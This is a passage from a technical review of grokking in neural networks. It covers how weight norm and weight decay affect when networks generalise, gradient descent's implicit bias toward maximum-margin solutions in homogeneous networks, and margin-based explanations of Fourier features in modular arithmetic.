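A larger sweep found a weaker relation. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular addition and division with 384 combinations of settings. Among the 297 runs that generalised, the time taken varied as λ^(−0.64) and η^(−0.50), whereas the formula gives an exponent of −1 for both. Making decay ten times weaker therefore multiplied the time by about 4.4 instead of 10. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Kataria measured time from the start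 of training, including the time to memorise. The fit also left out runs that had not generalised within 150,000 steps, which probably removed many of the slowest runs with weak decay.

### Larger starting weights on images, text and molecules

If the standard starting norm is usually below w_c, grokking should be rare in ordinary tasks but appear when the starting weights are made larger. Liu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 1,000 training images instead of the usual 60,000. A three-layer network with enlarged starting weights soon fitted these images, but its test accuracy improved only much later. This delay did not occur with standard starting weights and the full dataset.

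The effect was weaker on film reviews from IMDb. A recurrent network trained on 1,000 reviews, with starting weights six times as large as usual and a weight decay of 1, finished overfitting within 100 steps and began to generalise at around 1,000. On the QM9 dataset of small molecules, a network had to predict how easily an electric field distorts a molecule. With 200 training molecules and starting weights three times as large as usual, the test loss dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps. This run used no weight decay, so the delay formula cannot account for it. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to unspecified implicit regularisation.

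Modular addition shows grokking even with standard starting weights, and *Omnigrok* relates this to the learned vectors. When these are well arranged, the rest of the network has to distinguish only as many cases as there are answers, which is 113 for addition modulo 113. With random vectors, it needs a larger norm because it has to treat up to 12,769 pairs separately. A starting norm that suits random vectors is therefore too large for well-arranged ones. In a transformer trained on this task, the norm rose during memorisation, then fell below its starting value as the network generalised. When Liu and colleagues held the norm at 0.8 times its starting value throughout training, training and test accuracy rose together, with almost no delay.

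Experiments that hold the norm fixed give stronger evidence than a correlation, but their results are consistent with two claims. The network may need a norm near a particular value to learn the rule, or it may just learn the rule faster at a smaller norm. Distinguishing these claims requires holding the norm at several values and training for long enough at each.

The experiments with enlarged starting weights have another interpretation, because enlarging the weights changes more than their distance from a good radius. Doubling the weights of a three-layer homogeneous network multiplies its scores by 8, so a given change in the scores requires a change in the weights about 8 times smaller relative to their size. With very large weights, the network can therefore fit its data while its internal features hardly change, much like a linear model on fixed random features. Theorists call this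 lazy training, in contrast to rich training, in which the features adapt to the task.

Kumar and colleagues attribute grokking to a change from lazy to rich training, which does not require a particular weight norm. Weight decay could still shorten the delay, because shrinking the weights makes further changes larger relative to the weights themselves.

Vysogorets and colleagues observed the lazy part of this pattern without weight decay. When they made the starting weights of a fully connected network very large, it fitted all its training images of clothing but reached only about 75% test accuracy, ten points below the same network at the usual scale. LeNet-5 failed to train at all when its starting weights were made very large. Lazy training is therefore a plausible explanation of the delays on digits, but it does not explain all the effects of large starting weights.

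### Holding the norm at different values

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether networks must reach a particular weight norm to generalise or whether the norm only changes how quickly they do so. They first trained small networks on modular addition with ordinary weight decay and recorded the norm when test accuracy reached 90%. For modulus 59, this norm was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the training set contained 30% or 65% of the sums. It also hardly changed with the learning rate when decay was strong. On its own, this looks like good evidence for a critical radius.

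However, the radius varied with the weight decay and the modulus. It was about 49 with a decay of 3, 55 with a decay of 1 and 63 with a decay of 0.3. With the decay fixed, it rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus increased from 29 to 97.

Truong and colleagues then repeated the training from the same starting weights, but held the norm at a chosen value once the network had memorised its data. The table gives the median number of steps to generalise for modulus 59, over 16 random seeds.

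| Norm held at | Relative to free training | Steps with learning rate 0.001 | Steps with learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 85% | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 100% | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 115% | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 130% | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks could generalise at every norm in the table, so none of these values was required, but larger norms slowed them down. Between 85% and 125% of the free-training norm, the time they needed to generalise grew exponentially, roughly doubling with each additional 10%. Truong and colleagues call this a "causal delay law". If they had stopped training after 20,000 steps, the networks held at 71.0 would have seemed unable to generalise. The rise in *Omnigrok*'s test curve at large norms may likewise come partly from networks that needed more time.

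The table also helps to separate the effect of the norm from that of the relative step size, which is the size of each update compared with the size of the weights. Truong and colleagues cite an argument by Lyle and colleagues that the relative step size is what matters. Raising the norm from 46.4 to 71.0 reduces this ratio by about a third, but at the lower learning rate it made generalisation 19 times slower. Raising the learning rate eightfold made generalisation only 1.7 to 3.2 times faster. The relative step size is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

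Rescaling the weights after each step also cancels weight decay almost completely, because decay multiplies all the weight matrices by the same factor and the rescaling undoes this. These networks therefore learned the general rule from the loss gradient alone, which fits the idea that decay mainly affects how soon networks learn it.

The effect occurred only if the norm stayed at its new value. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let training continue normally, the norm returned to its usual course and the time to generalise changed by at most about 15%. Starting with small weights did not help either, because the norm again returned to its usual course. A norm that is too small can also be harmful. For modulus 31, networks held at 85% of the free-training norm memorised their data but did not generalise within the time allowed.

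The experiment is carefully controlled, with identical starting weights across conditions, but it comes from one group's preprint and no one has independently replicated it. Its clearest results are for small networks on one kind of task. On sparse parity, where the label depends on a few of many input bits, holding the norm high delayed generalisation no more than weaker decay did.

Kataria's sweep gives correlational evidence that the weight norm affects how soon a network generalises. Kataria tracked the norm in 20 runs, of which 14 had a clear delay between memorising and generalising. The norm fell in all 14, to a median of 42% of its value at memorisation. Its value at memorisation did not predict when the network generalised, but networks whose norm fell faster generalised sooner. Every run used weight decay, though, and stronger decay could have caused both the faster fall and the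 earlier generalisation. Fourteen runs are also too few to rule out a moderate effect of the absolute norm. Kataria is the paper's only author and ran most settings with only one seed.

### Generalisation without a falling norm

Some networks generalise while their weight norm rises. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), a transformer without weight decay learned addition modulo 107 from 20% of the sums while its norm grew. It trained on both the correct answers and the probabilities produced by a teacher, a transformer that had already learned addition modulo 113. Without the teacher, networks trained on 20% of the sums did not generalise within 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. With 30% of the sums and no teacher, the network with weight decay generalised after the usual delay, but the one without it did not generalise within 15,000 steps.

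This workshop paper therefore refutes the claim that the norm must fall before a network can generalise. It does not show that the norm is irrelevant when a network must learn the rule from labels alone, because the teacher's probabilities contain information that the labels lack. Golechha (2024) is a more direct challenge. According to Truong and colleagues, it found grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm was rising and outside the range that *Omnigrok* predicts. Golechha concluded that the norm merely correlates with generalisation. Truong and colleagues also cite Notsawo and colleagues, who found that penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights led to grokking, often while the norm grew.

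Weight decay may also help by keeping the network's scores small enough to avoid harmful rounding errors. Without decay, the scores keep growing after the network has fitted its data. Suppose there are two classes and the correct score leads by 17. The loss is then log(1 + e⁻¹⁷), but e⁻¹⁷ is about 0.00000004, so a computer using standard 32-bit numbers rounds the sum to exactly 1. The computed loss is zero, and the part of the gradient that would raise the correct score disappears. Prieto and colleagues (2025) proposed that this numerical failure of softmax can prevent grokking when there is no weight decay.

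Their remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. A score x gets a weight of x + 1 if it is at least 0, and 1/(1 − x) if it is negative. If the correct class scores 17 and the other scores 0, the weights are 18 and 1, so the correct class has a probability of 18/19 and the loss is about 0.05, which still produces a useful gradient. *When Data Falls Short* reports that networks grokked after about 6,000 steps with StableMax, compared with on the order of 10,000 in other papers, but it did not run a matched control.

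Rounding errors cannot be the whole reason that decay helps. The network that failed to generalise within 15,000 steps without decay was apparently already using StableMax. *Omnigrok* trained networks on handwritten digits with a squared loss, which does not involve softmax, and weight decay still determined when they generalised. Rounding errors may explain why some networks never generalise without decay, but not why stronger decay makes networks generalise sooner.

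Two months before the fixed-norm experiment, largely the same researchers had argued against the norm as the explanation for grokking. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposed that grokking depends instead on how a network's internal activity is distributed over different directions. This was measured with spectral entropy, which is high when the activity is spread evenly and low when a few directions dominate. In transformers learning addition modulo 97, the entropy fell before test accuracy rose in all ten runs, while the norm rose and then levelled off. At the learning rate and decay used, decay alone would have shrunk the weights about a millionfold between memorisation and generalisation, so the loss gradient must have been counteracting it throughout. The simple delay formula leaves out this effect.

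To test the role of entropy, they mixed 10% of another example's internal activity into that of each example during training, which kept the activity spread out. The average time to generalise rose from 14,360 to 19,420 steps. When they also rescaled the weights so that the norm followed the same course as in ordinary training, 28 of 30 networks generalised, after 22,664 steps on average. Networks with the same norm history can therefore generalise at very different times.

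This result shows that something other than the norm affects the timing, but not that the factor is entropy. Mixing examples also blurs the information that the network learns from, which might slow learning whatever happens to the entropy. The result also doesn't show that the norm has no effect, because generalisation came even later when the researchers controlled the norm as well, although the numbers of seeds differ. The preprint also contains a reporting error, since its 95% confidence interval for the correlation between norm and entropy, from −0.049 to 0.050, excludes its estimate of −0.248.

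### Why the norm can affect speed

These experiments count against the idea that networks generalise at a fixed weight norm. The norm at generalisation varies with the strength of weight decay and the size of the task, networks can generalise when held well above or below that norm, and some generalise while their norm is rising. There is better evidence that weight norm affects how quickly networks generalise, though it comes mainly from networks without normalisation trained on modular arithmetic.

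Even there, the norm probably acts through the confidence of the predictions. Vysogorets and colleagues showed that gradient descent on a homogeneous network follows the same path at any norm if the temperature and learning rate change to match. A larger norm therefore cannot slow such a network by itself. It makes the predictions more confident, which reduces the loss on examples the network already fits and weakens the gradient that could still improve its features. Truong and colleagues' networks have three weight matrices in a row, so raising the norm from 46.4 to 71.0 could multiply the scores by about 3.6. Holding the norm high while dividing the scores by a matching temperature would test this explanation, but they did not run that experiment.

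Truong and colleagues' results with layer normalisation fit this account. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, so the scale of the weights before it hardly affects the output. In a one-layer transformer with layer normalisation, the total norm at generalisation varied by 15 to 17% with the amount of training data, while the norm of the final matrix, which sets the size of the scores, varied by only 3 to 5%. Holding the norm of any single group of weights above its usual value delayed generalisation at most about twofold. With layer normalisation removed, raising the total norm from 85% to 115% of its value in free training increased the median time to generalise from 718 to 73,966 steps. The total weight norm is therefore a poor predictor of when networks with layer normalisation will generalise.

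## Why gradient descent enlarges the margin of homogeneous networks

Truong and colleagues held the weight norm fixed. Without this constraint or weight decay, the norm of a classifier keeps growing after it has fitted its training data, because the usual classification losses never reach zero. This growth slowly turns the weights towards a larger normalised margin. The effect is easiest to follow in a linear model, where the final direction of the weights is known exactly.

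### Logistic regression on separable data

Logistic regression trains a linear classifier, which predicts the positive class when w·x is above zero and the negative class otherwise. An example x with label y = ±1 has margin y(w·x), and its loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is close to e^(−margin) when the margin is large. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies gradient descent on this loss when some linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly.

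In that case the weights must grow forever. Let w* be a weight vector that separates the classes. Each example pushes w in the direction that raises its own margin, and every push has a positive component along w*. The pushes therefore cannot cancel, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w. But with a small enough learning rate, gradient descent drives the gradient towards zero. This is possible only if all the margins go to infinity, which requires the norm of w to go to infinity too.

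As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient. Suppose two examples have margins of 5 and 10. Their contributions to the gradient are about e⁻⁵ and e⁻¹⁰, so the first is about 148 times as large. If the weights double, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary matter, and the direction of w becomes a positively weighted sum of them. The same property characterises the solution of a support vector machine, a classical method that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training points.

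Take a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative example at (0, −2). Their margins are w₁ and 2w₂. For simplicity, let the loss be exactly e^(−margin) and start from w = (0, 0). Gradient flow then has the exact solution

w₁ = log(1 + t), w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t).

| Time t | w | Training loss | w₂/w₁ | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.69, 0.80) | 0.70 | 1.16 | 0.653 |
| 10 | (2.40, 1.86) | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.791 |
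| 1,000 | (6.91, 4.15) | 0.0012 | 0.60 | 0.857 |
| 1,000,000 | (13.82, 7.60) | 0.0000012 | 0.55 | 0.876 |
| Limit | infinite | 0 | 0.50 | 0.894 |

At first the negative example pushes harder because it lies further from the origin, so w sets off in the direction (1, 2). The margin of that example then grows faster, its push fades, and the positive example gains influence. The direction approaches (1, 0.5), where the boundary is 0.894 away from both points. No boundary through the origin can keep a greater distance from both. (In a linear model, the normalised margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. This is no longer true in a network with hidden layers.)

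Soudry and colleagues proved that for any separable dataset

w(t) = ŵ log t + r(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The remainder r(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. In the example, ŵ is (1, 0.5) and r(t) approaches (0, 0.69). The starting weights affect only the remainder, so the final direction does not depend on them. With squared loss, by contrast, the starting weights can affect the final solution permanently, as they did in the two-weight model of Krogh and Hertz's argument.

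The margin converges extremely slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the best one shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Between times 1,000 and 1,000,000 in the table, the loss drops a thousandfold while the normalised margin rises by about 2%.

If the final direction misclassifies a new example, the growing norm makes the classifier more confident in its mistake. A margin of −1 gives a loss of 1.31, and a margin of −2 gives 2.13. The average loss on new data can therefore rise while the error rate falls. Soudry and colleagues saw this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Most of that improvement came by epoch 400, when the network had fitted all but 0.07% of its training data. After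 that, the held-out error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%.

The result depends on the exponential tail of the loss, which makes the examples closest to the decision boundary dominate the gradient. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) examined which tails have this effect in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Soudry and colleagues report that losses that fall only as a power of the margin do not lead to the maximum-margin direction. The optimiser also matters, since Adam can converge to a different direction.

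### The theorem for homogeneous networks

Lyu and Li extended the analysis from linear models to homogeneous networks of any depth. Their theorem makes no assumption about the width of the network or its starting weights. For gradient flow it requires the following:

- The network is homogeneous, with any exponent L above zero.
- The loss has an exponential tail, as the exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses do.
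- At some time, the total training loss is below a threshold that guarantees perfect training accuracy.
- The output satisfies a mild regularity condition, which ReLU networks meet.

With the exponential loss, the threshold is 1. If the sum of the terms e^(−margin) is below 1, each term is below 1, so every margin is positive. The theorem applies only after the loss falls below this threshold, so it does not explain how the network came to fit its data.

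The result covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow. For gradient descent with finite steps, it requires the network's output to be twice continuously differentiable with respect to the parameters, which rules out ReLU. It also requires a small enough learning rate, although the upper limit on that rate rises as the loss falls.

The normalised margin itself can dip for short periods, because training lowers the total loss and may briefly sacrifice the closest example for the benefit of others. Lyu and Li therefore worked with a smoothed margin. Write ℓ for the total exponential loss over the training set. The smoothed margin is

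log(1/ℓ) / ‖θ‖^L.

The numerator is close to the output margin. If three examples have margins of 5, 6 and 9, then ℓ is 0.00934 and log(1/ℓ) is 4.67, slightly below the smallest margin. For N examples, the difference is never more than log N, which is about 11 for 60,000 examples. Dividing by ‖θ‖^L shrinks this difference towards zero, because the norm grows without limit. In the two-example model, the smoothed and ordinary normalised margins are 0.71 and 0.79 at time 10, and 0.862 and 0.876 at time 1,000,000.

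Lyu and Li proved that once the network separates the training data, the smoothed margin never falls, and that it strictly rises whenever the direction of θ changes. Training also drives the loss to zero and the norm of θ to infinity.

### Why the smoothed margin never falls

The proof splits the motion of the parameters θ into two parts. The radial part, with speed v, moves θ directly away from the origin and changes only its length. The tangential part, with speed u, is perpendicular to θ and changes only its direction. Here ρ is the norm ‖θ‖ and qₙ is the margin of example n.

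Homogeneity fixes how quickly the norm grows. Increasing all the parameters by a small percentage increases each qₙ by L times that percentage, which means that θ·∇qₙ = L·qₙ. The velocity under gradient flow is the sum of e^(−qₙ)∇qₙ over the examples, so

ρv = θ·(velocity) = L · Σ qₙe^(−qₙ) ≥ L · ℓ · log(1/ℓ).

The inequality holds because every margin is at least log(1/ℓ).

The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed, v² + u². The relative growth rate of log(1/ℓ), the numerator of the smoothed margin, is therefore

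(v² + u²) / (ℓ log(1/ℓ)) ≥ L(v² + u²)/(ρv) = Lv/ρ + Lu²/(ρv).

The denominator ρ^L has a relative growth rate of exactly Lv/ρ. Subtracting this leaves

relative growth rate of the smoothed margin ≥ Lu²/(ρv) ≥ 0.

Moving outwards thus raises the numerator at least as fast as the denominator. Any change of direction lowers the loss without adding to the norm, so it also raises the ratio.

### Where the direction ends up

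A quantity that keeps rising may still level off far below its maximum. To describe the end point, Lyu and Li used the max-margin problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to qₙ ≥ 1 for every training example.

Solving this problem is the same as maximising the normalised margin. In the earlier three-layer example, with an output margin of 2 and a norm of 10, dividing all the weights by the cube root of 2 reduces the output margin to 1 and the norm to 7.94. Weights with the same initial norm but a larger normalised margin could shrink further before their output margin reached 1, so the direction with the largest normalised margin gives the smallest norm.

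Lyu and Li showed that the directions that training approaches are KKT points of this problem, after rescaling. At a KKT point,

θ = Σ αₙ∇qₙ,

where no αₙ is negative and αₙ is zero for every example whose margin exceeds 1. The parameter vector is then a weighted sum of the gradients of the closest examples, much as ŵ was a sum of the closest examples themselves.

The inequality for the smoothed margin explains why training approaches such points. The smoothed margin increases when θ changes direction, but it has an upper limit, so there must be arbitrarily late times at which θ barely changes direction while its norm grows. At those times the velocity of θ is nearly parallel to θ. The velocity is also a sum of the gradients ∇qₙ with positive weights, dominated by the closest examples, so θ nearly satisfies the KKT condition.

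This argument left open whether the direction converges or keeps moving among several KKT points. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles for ever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for homogeneous networks that are "definable", a technical condition that excludes functions with endless oscillations. Networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers satisfy it. They proved that the path of the direction θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so the direction converges, and so does the normalised margin of each training example.

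In Ji and Telgarsky's experiments on CIFAR images, these margins levelled off both in a homogeneous version of AlexNet and in DenseNet. DenseNet has biases and skip connections, which the proof does not allow.

### What a KKT point does not guarantee

In the linear model, the max-margin problem is convex, so every KKT point is the global optimum. For a network, a KKT point may not be the global optimum, as in the two-phase theorem of Boursier and colleagues. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, showed that gradient flow can end at a KKT point that is not even a local optimum.

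In their example, a ReLU network with two hidden units has to classify two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both in the positive class. Suppose the first unit starts out active for both inputs, with a positive outgoing weight, and the second is active for neither. An inactive ReLU passes on no gradient, so the second unit never changes. The first unit therefore has to classify both inputs, and it can do so only through the small second coordinate they share. When the network is scaled to an output margin of 1, the first unit ends with incoming weights (0, 2) and outgoing weight 2, which gives a squared norm of 8.

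If each unit fitted one example, a squared norm of 3.88 would be enough. Training therefore reaches a normalised margin of 1/8 = 0.125, although 1/3.88 = 0.258 is possible. The ratio of the best possible margin to the one training reaches has no upper limit. Replacing ¼ by 1/100 in both inputs raises the squared norm at the end of training to 200, while the best solution still has a squared norm of about 4.

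A small change improves the solution. Tilting the first unit's incoming weights from (0, 2) to (0.01, 1.96) keeps the score of the first example at 1 but lowers that of the second to 0.96. A second unit with small weights can add the missing 0.04, and the total squared norm still falls to 7.92. The original solution satisfies the KKT condition despite this improvement because the second unit's contribution is a product of two small weights, which is zero to first order.

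Vardi and colleagues note that standard random initialisation produces such a start with a fixed positive probability. Here that probability is about 0.6% if the starting weights point in random directions. In a wide network, some unit will almost certainly be active for one example and not the other, so this trap becomes very unlikely, though wide networks may still have others.

Another of their counterexamples is a network without ReLUs that computes a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. The only training example is (1, 2), in the positive class. If a₂ and b₂ start at exactly zero, they stay there, because the gradient of each is proportional to the other. The network then uses only x₁, the smaller input, and has a normalised margin of 0.5, half the maximum.

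A start at exactly zero is artificial, but even with a small nonzero start, the eventual limit can matter little in practice. Let a₁ and b₁ start at 1, and a₂ and b₂ at 0.1. Gradient flow now approaches the maximum normalised margin of 1, but a₂ overtakes a₁ only when both have reached 10. By then the score is 300 and the loss is about 10⁻¹³⁰. When the loss is 10⁻¹⁰, already tiny by ordinary standards, the normalised margin is only 0.57.

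In the table, "KKT point only" means that Vardi and colleagues found a case in which the end point is not a local optimum. They also found conditions under which it is at least a local optimum.

| Network | What gradient flow reaches once it has separated the data |
|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected, any depth | Global optimum |
| Linear, two layers, no shared weights, no hidden unit ending with zero incoming weights | Global optimum |
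| ReLU, two layers, no shared weights, every hidden unit ending with non-zero input on every training example | Local optimum, not always global |
| ReLU, two layers, fully connected, no further condition | KKT point only |
| Two layers with shared weights, as in a convolution | KKT point only |
| Three or more layers, some connections missing | KKT point only |

The positive result for linear networks is strong, but these networks can only draw flat boundaries. The condition for ReLU networks is hard to justify because one can check it only after training has converged. For the deep ReLU networks people train, the theory therefore guarantees that the smoothed margin does not fall, but not that it ends near its maximum.

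### How slowly the margin grows

Lyu and Li also worked out how fast the loss falls and the norm grows. For large t, up to constant factors,

loss ≈ 1 / (t(log t)^(2 − 2/L)), ‖θ‖ ≈ (log t)^(1/L).

With L = 1, these are the rates that Soudry and colleagues found for linear models. The loss is roughly e^(−margin), so a loss near 1/t means an output margin near log t. By homogeneity, the norm then grows as the L-th root of log t. If a three-layer network followed the formula exactly, its output margin would double between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, because log t doubles. Its norm would rise by only 26% over those steps, since the cube root of 2 is 1.26, and would not double until step 10²⁴.

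Lyu and Li tested the theory by training a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, using stochastic gradient descent without momentum. They trained one version with biases in every layer and another with biases only in the first layer, where they do not break homogeneity. In these runs, they divided the output margin by the product of the layer norms instead of by ‖θ‖^L.

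With a constant learning rate of 0.01, both networks fitted the training images after about 100 epochs. The normalised margin then kept rising, but was still only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. The network with biases behaved similarly, although the theorem does not cover it.

The growth is slow because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. But the curvature of the loss also shrinks, so larger steps become safe. Lyu and Li therefore set the learning rate to a number α divided by the previous epoch's average loss. They increased α by 15% after each epoch that lowered the loss, and otherwise reduced it by 7% and ran the epoch again. The table shows the results for the homogeneous network.

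| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

After 10,000 epochs, the margin was more than six times as large as with the constant learning rate. The margin also rose when a version of VGGNet, a deeper image network, was trained on CIFAR-10. These results support the theorem's prediction that the margin grows, and extend it to random batches and finite steps.

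They also show that training has to continue until the loss is extremely small. A standard 64-bit number cannot represent a loss of 10⁻⁸⁸², so Lyu and Li rewrote the calculation to track the loss relative to its previous value. In ordinary 32-bit training, the rounding errors described earlier could stop the margin from growing much sooner. Test accuracy did not improve while the margin grew twentyfold, although Lyu and Li found that longer training made the network somewhat more robust to altered inputs.

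### The same target from vanishing weight decay

Weight decay also leads to the max-margin problem, but in a different way. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that as the weight decay coefficient λ goes to zero, the normalised margin of the global minimiser of the penalised loss approaches the largest value the architecture can achieve. The theorem holds for homogeneous networks of any depth and width, provided the network can separate the training data.

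The reason is a trade-off between confidence and size. For a direction with normalised margin γ, the penalised loss at norm ρ is roughly

e^(−γρ^L) + (λ/2)ρ².

A direction with a larger γ reaches the same loss with a smaller norm, so its penalty is smaller. In the two-unit ReLU network above, with λ = 0.001, the solution that gradient flow found has a penalised loss of 0.029 at the scale that minimises it, compared with 0.015 for the solution with one unit for each example. As λ falls, the best norm grows and the closest examples dominate the loss, so the choice between directions depends increasingly on γ alone.

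This guarantee is stronger than Lyu and Li's because it concerns the maximum margin, not just a KKT point. But it applies to the best solution of the penalised problem, which training may not find. In the two-unit example, training with decay still ends at the poor solution, although a much better one has a lower penalised loss. The inactive second unit receives no gradient from the loss, and decay shrinks it towards zero without changing its direction.

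Wei and colleagues proved that a form of noisy gradient descent finds the global minimum for two-layer networks of infinite width, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. At each step, their method in effect replaces a tiny share of the hidden units with random new ones, which would let it succeed in the example above. The proof also assumes a smoother activation than ReLU. No comparable guarantee covers ordinary training of finite ReLU networks.

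The theorem also concerns the limit as λ goes to zero. For any fixed λ > 0, the norm and the margins stay finite, and examples other than the closest still affect the direction. The linear model with examples at (1, 0) and (0, −2) shows how large this effect is, because its penalised loss has only one minimum.

| Training without decay until time | Normalised margin | Training to the end with λ equal to | Normalised margin |
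|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.791 | 0.1 | 0.791 |
| 1,000 | 0.857 | 0.001 | 0.853 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.876 | 0.000001 | 0.874 |
| Limit | 0.894 | approaching 0 | 0.894 |

Stopping training without decay at time t gives nearly the same margin as training to convergence with λ = 1/t. Without decay, the loss gradient is about 1/t at time t, so decay of strength λ roughly balances it at t = 1/λ, ignoring a logarithmic factor. In this model, stronger decay gives a smaller normalised margin because it stops the weights growing sooner. If networks behaved the same way, a larger margin could not explain why moderate decay does better than none.

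Weight decay can enlarge the normalised margin when the starting weights are large. Wei and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 20 inputs on 200 synthetic examples, drawing every starting weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. They ran 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and averaged the results over 20 trials. The network fitted its training data within 50 steps with or without decay, but with decay it ended with a larger normalised margin and higher test accuracy. Without decay, few hidden units changed which examples they were active for, a sign of lazy training.

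The starting weights probably explain the difference. At the decay strength in this experiment, a weight with no loss gradient would shrink to about 14% of its initial value by the end of training. Without decay, the random starting weights remain, and the learned weights outgrow them slowly because they grow only logarithmically. Lyu and Li's theorem does not rule out a large margin without decay, but 20,000 steps were too few to reach one. Bartlett and colleagues saw no such gain from decay on CIFAR-10, so the result on this synthetic task may depend on its unusually large starting weights.

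## What margin maximisation explains about learned features and test accuracy

A larger normalised margin on the training data does not guarantee better predictions. Farhang and colleagues found that networks with nearly equal margins could have very different test accuracy. To infer test accuracy from margin maximisation, one has to know which function the max-margin network computes. Theorists have identified this function for a few tasks whose labels follow a simple rule.

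### Why modular addition leads to single frequencies

Nanda and colleagues found that a transformer adds modulo 113 by rotation, using a few frequencies. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived a similar method from the margin alone. Their network has one hidden layer, whose units square their input instead of applying ReLU. Each hidden unit has three lists of p numbers, u, v and w. Given the sum a + b modulo a prime p, it adds

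(u(a) + v(b))² · w(c)

to the score of each candidate answer c.

The theorem concerns the complete table of p² sums. The margin is the smallest lead in the table, which is hard to maximise directly, so Morwani and colleagues began with the right answer's lead over the average wrong answer, averaged over all sums. This average is never below the margin, and it adds up separate contributions from the hidden units, so they could optimise one unit at a time.

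When we expand the square, the terms u(a)² and v(b)² drop out. For a fixed a, the right answer takes each of the p values once as b varies, so these terms raise right and wrong answers equally on average. Only 2u(a)v(b)w(a + b) remains. We then split each list into waves of different frequencies, as in a Fourier transform. Waves of different frequencies cancel in the average, so each frequency contributes the product of its three amplitudes in u, v and w.

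With the best phases, that product grows as the 3/2 power of the squared norm the unit devotes to the frequency. A unit that divides its squared norm equally between two frequencies contributes 2 × 0.5^(3/2) = 0.71 times as much as it would by devoting it all to one. Each unit therefore contributes most when it uses a single frequency, much as only the most efficient circuit remained in the toy model with κ above 2.

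A network that used only one frequency would score some wrong answers almost as high as the right one. The max-margin network uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. If they count equally, the cosines add up to (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −1/2 for each wrong answer. With p = 113, these scores are 56 and −0.5. Since all wrong answers tie, the right answer's average lead over them equals its smallest lead, and the network that maximises the average lead also maximises the margin. This construction takes 4(p − 1) hidden units.

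The theorem uses an unusual norm, computed by cubing the Euclidean length of each unit's weights, adding the cubes and taking the cube root. Doubling a unit's weights multiplies its output by 8, so a given total output requires the same norm whether one unit produces it or fifty do. Ordinary weight decay penalises squared lengths, so the penalty is larger when the output is spread over many units, and the proof no longer works.

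Morwani and colleagues trained such a network with 500 hidden units on addition modulo 71, penalising the norm from the theorem. Its margin approached the predicted maximum, and nearly every unit learned a single frequency. In a ReLU network with an ordinary squared-norm penalty, a typical unit had about 90% of its power at one frequency. Both networks used all the frequencies about equally. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used only 5 of the 56 available, which the theorem does not explain. One possible reason is that ordinary weight decay penalises the use of additional frequencies in deeper networks.

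### Memorising the table instead

Other networks can also fit the whole table. Morwani and colleagues constructed one that memorises it, with two hidden units for each sum and no preferred frequency. At its smallest norm, this network has a normalised margin of about 0.385/n when it stores n sums. The Fourier network has a margin of

√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)),

which does not depend on n. For p = 71 and all 5,041 sums, the Fourier network's margin is six times as large. Below about 830 sums, the memorising network has the larger margin.

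This crossover is a version of the critical dataset size in Varma and colleagues' theory. For p = 113, it lies near 1,700 training examples, within the range where they saw semi-grokking. The agreement may be a coincidence, because they trained transformers with ordinary weight decay, and more efficient ways of memorising would move the crossover.

The same proof method covers two other tasks. One is sparse parity, in which each of the n inputs is 1 or −1 and the label is the product of k of them. If the hidden units raise their input to the power k, every active unit of the max-margin network has nonzero weights only on the k relevant inputs, and those weights are equal in size. A network with 40 hidden units, trained on a task with 4 relevant inputs out of 10, approached the predicted margin.

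The other task is composition in a finite group, such as carrying out two permutations in turn. Irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches composing the elements, and an irreducible one cannot be broken into smaller ones. Each unit of the max-margin network uses a single irreducible representation. For permutations of up to five objects, the network uses all of them except the trivial one, and trained networks did too. For some other groups, the network uses only some of them.

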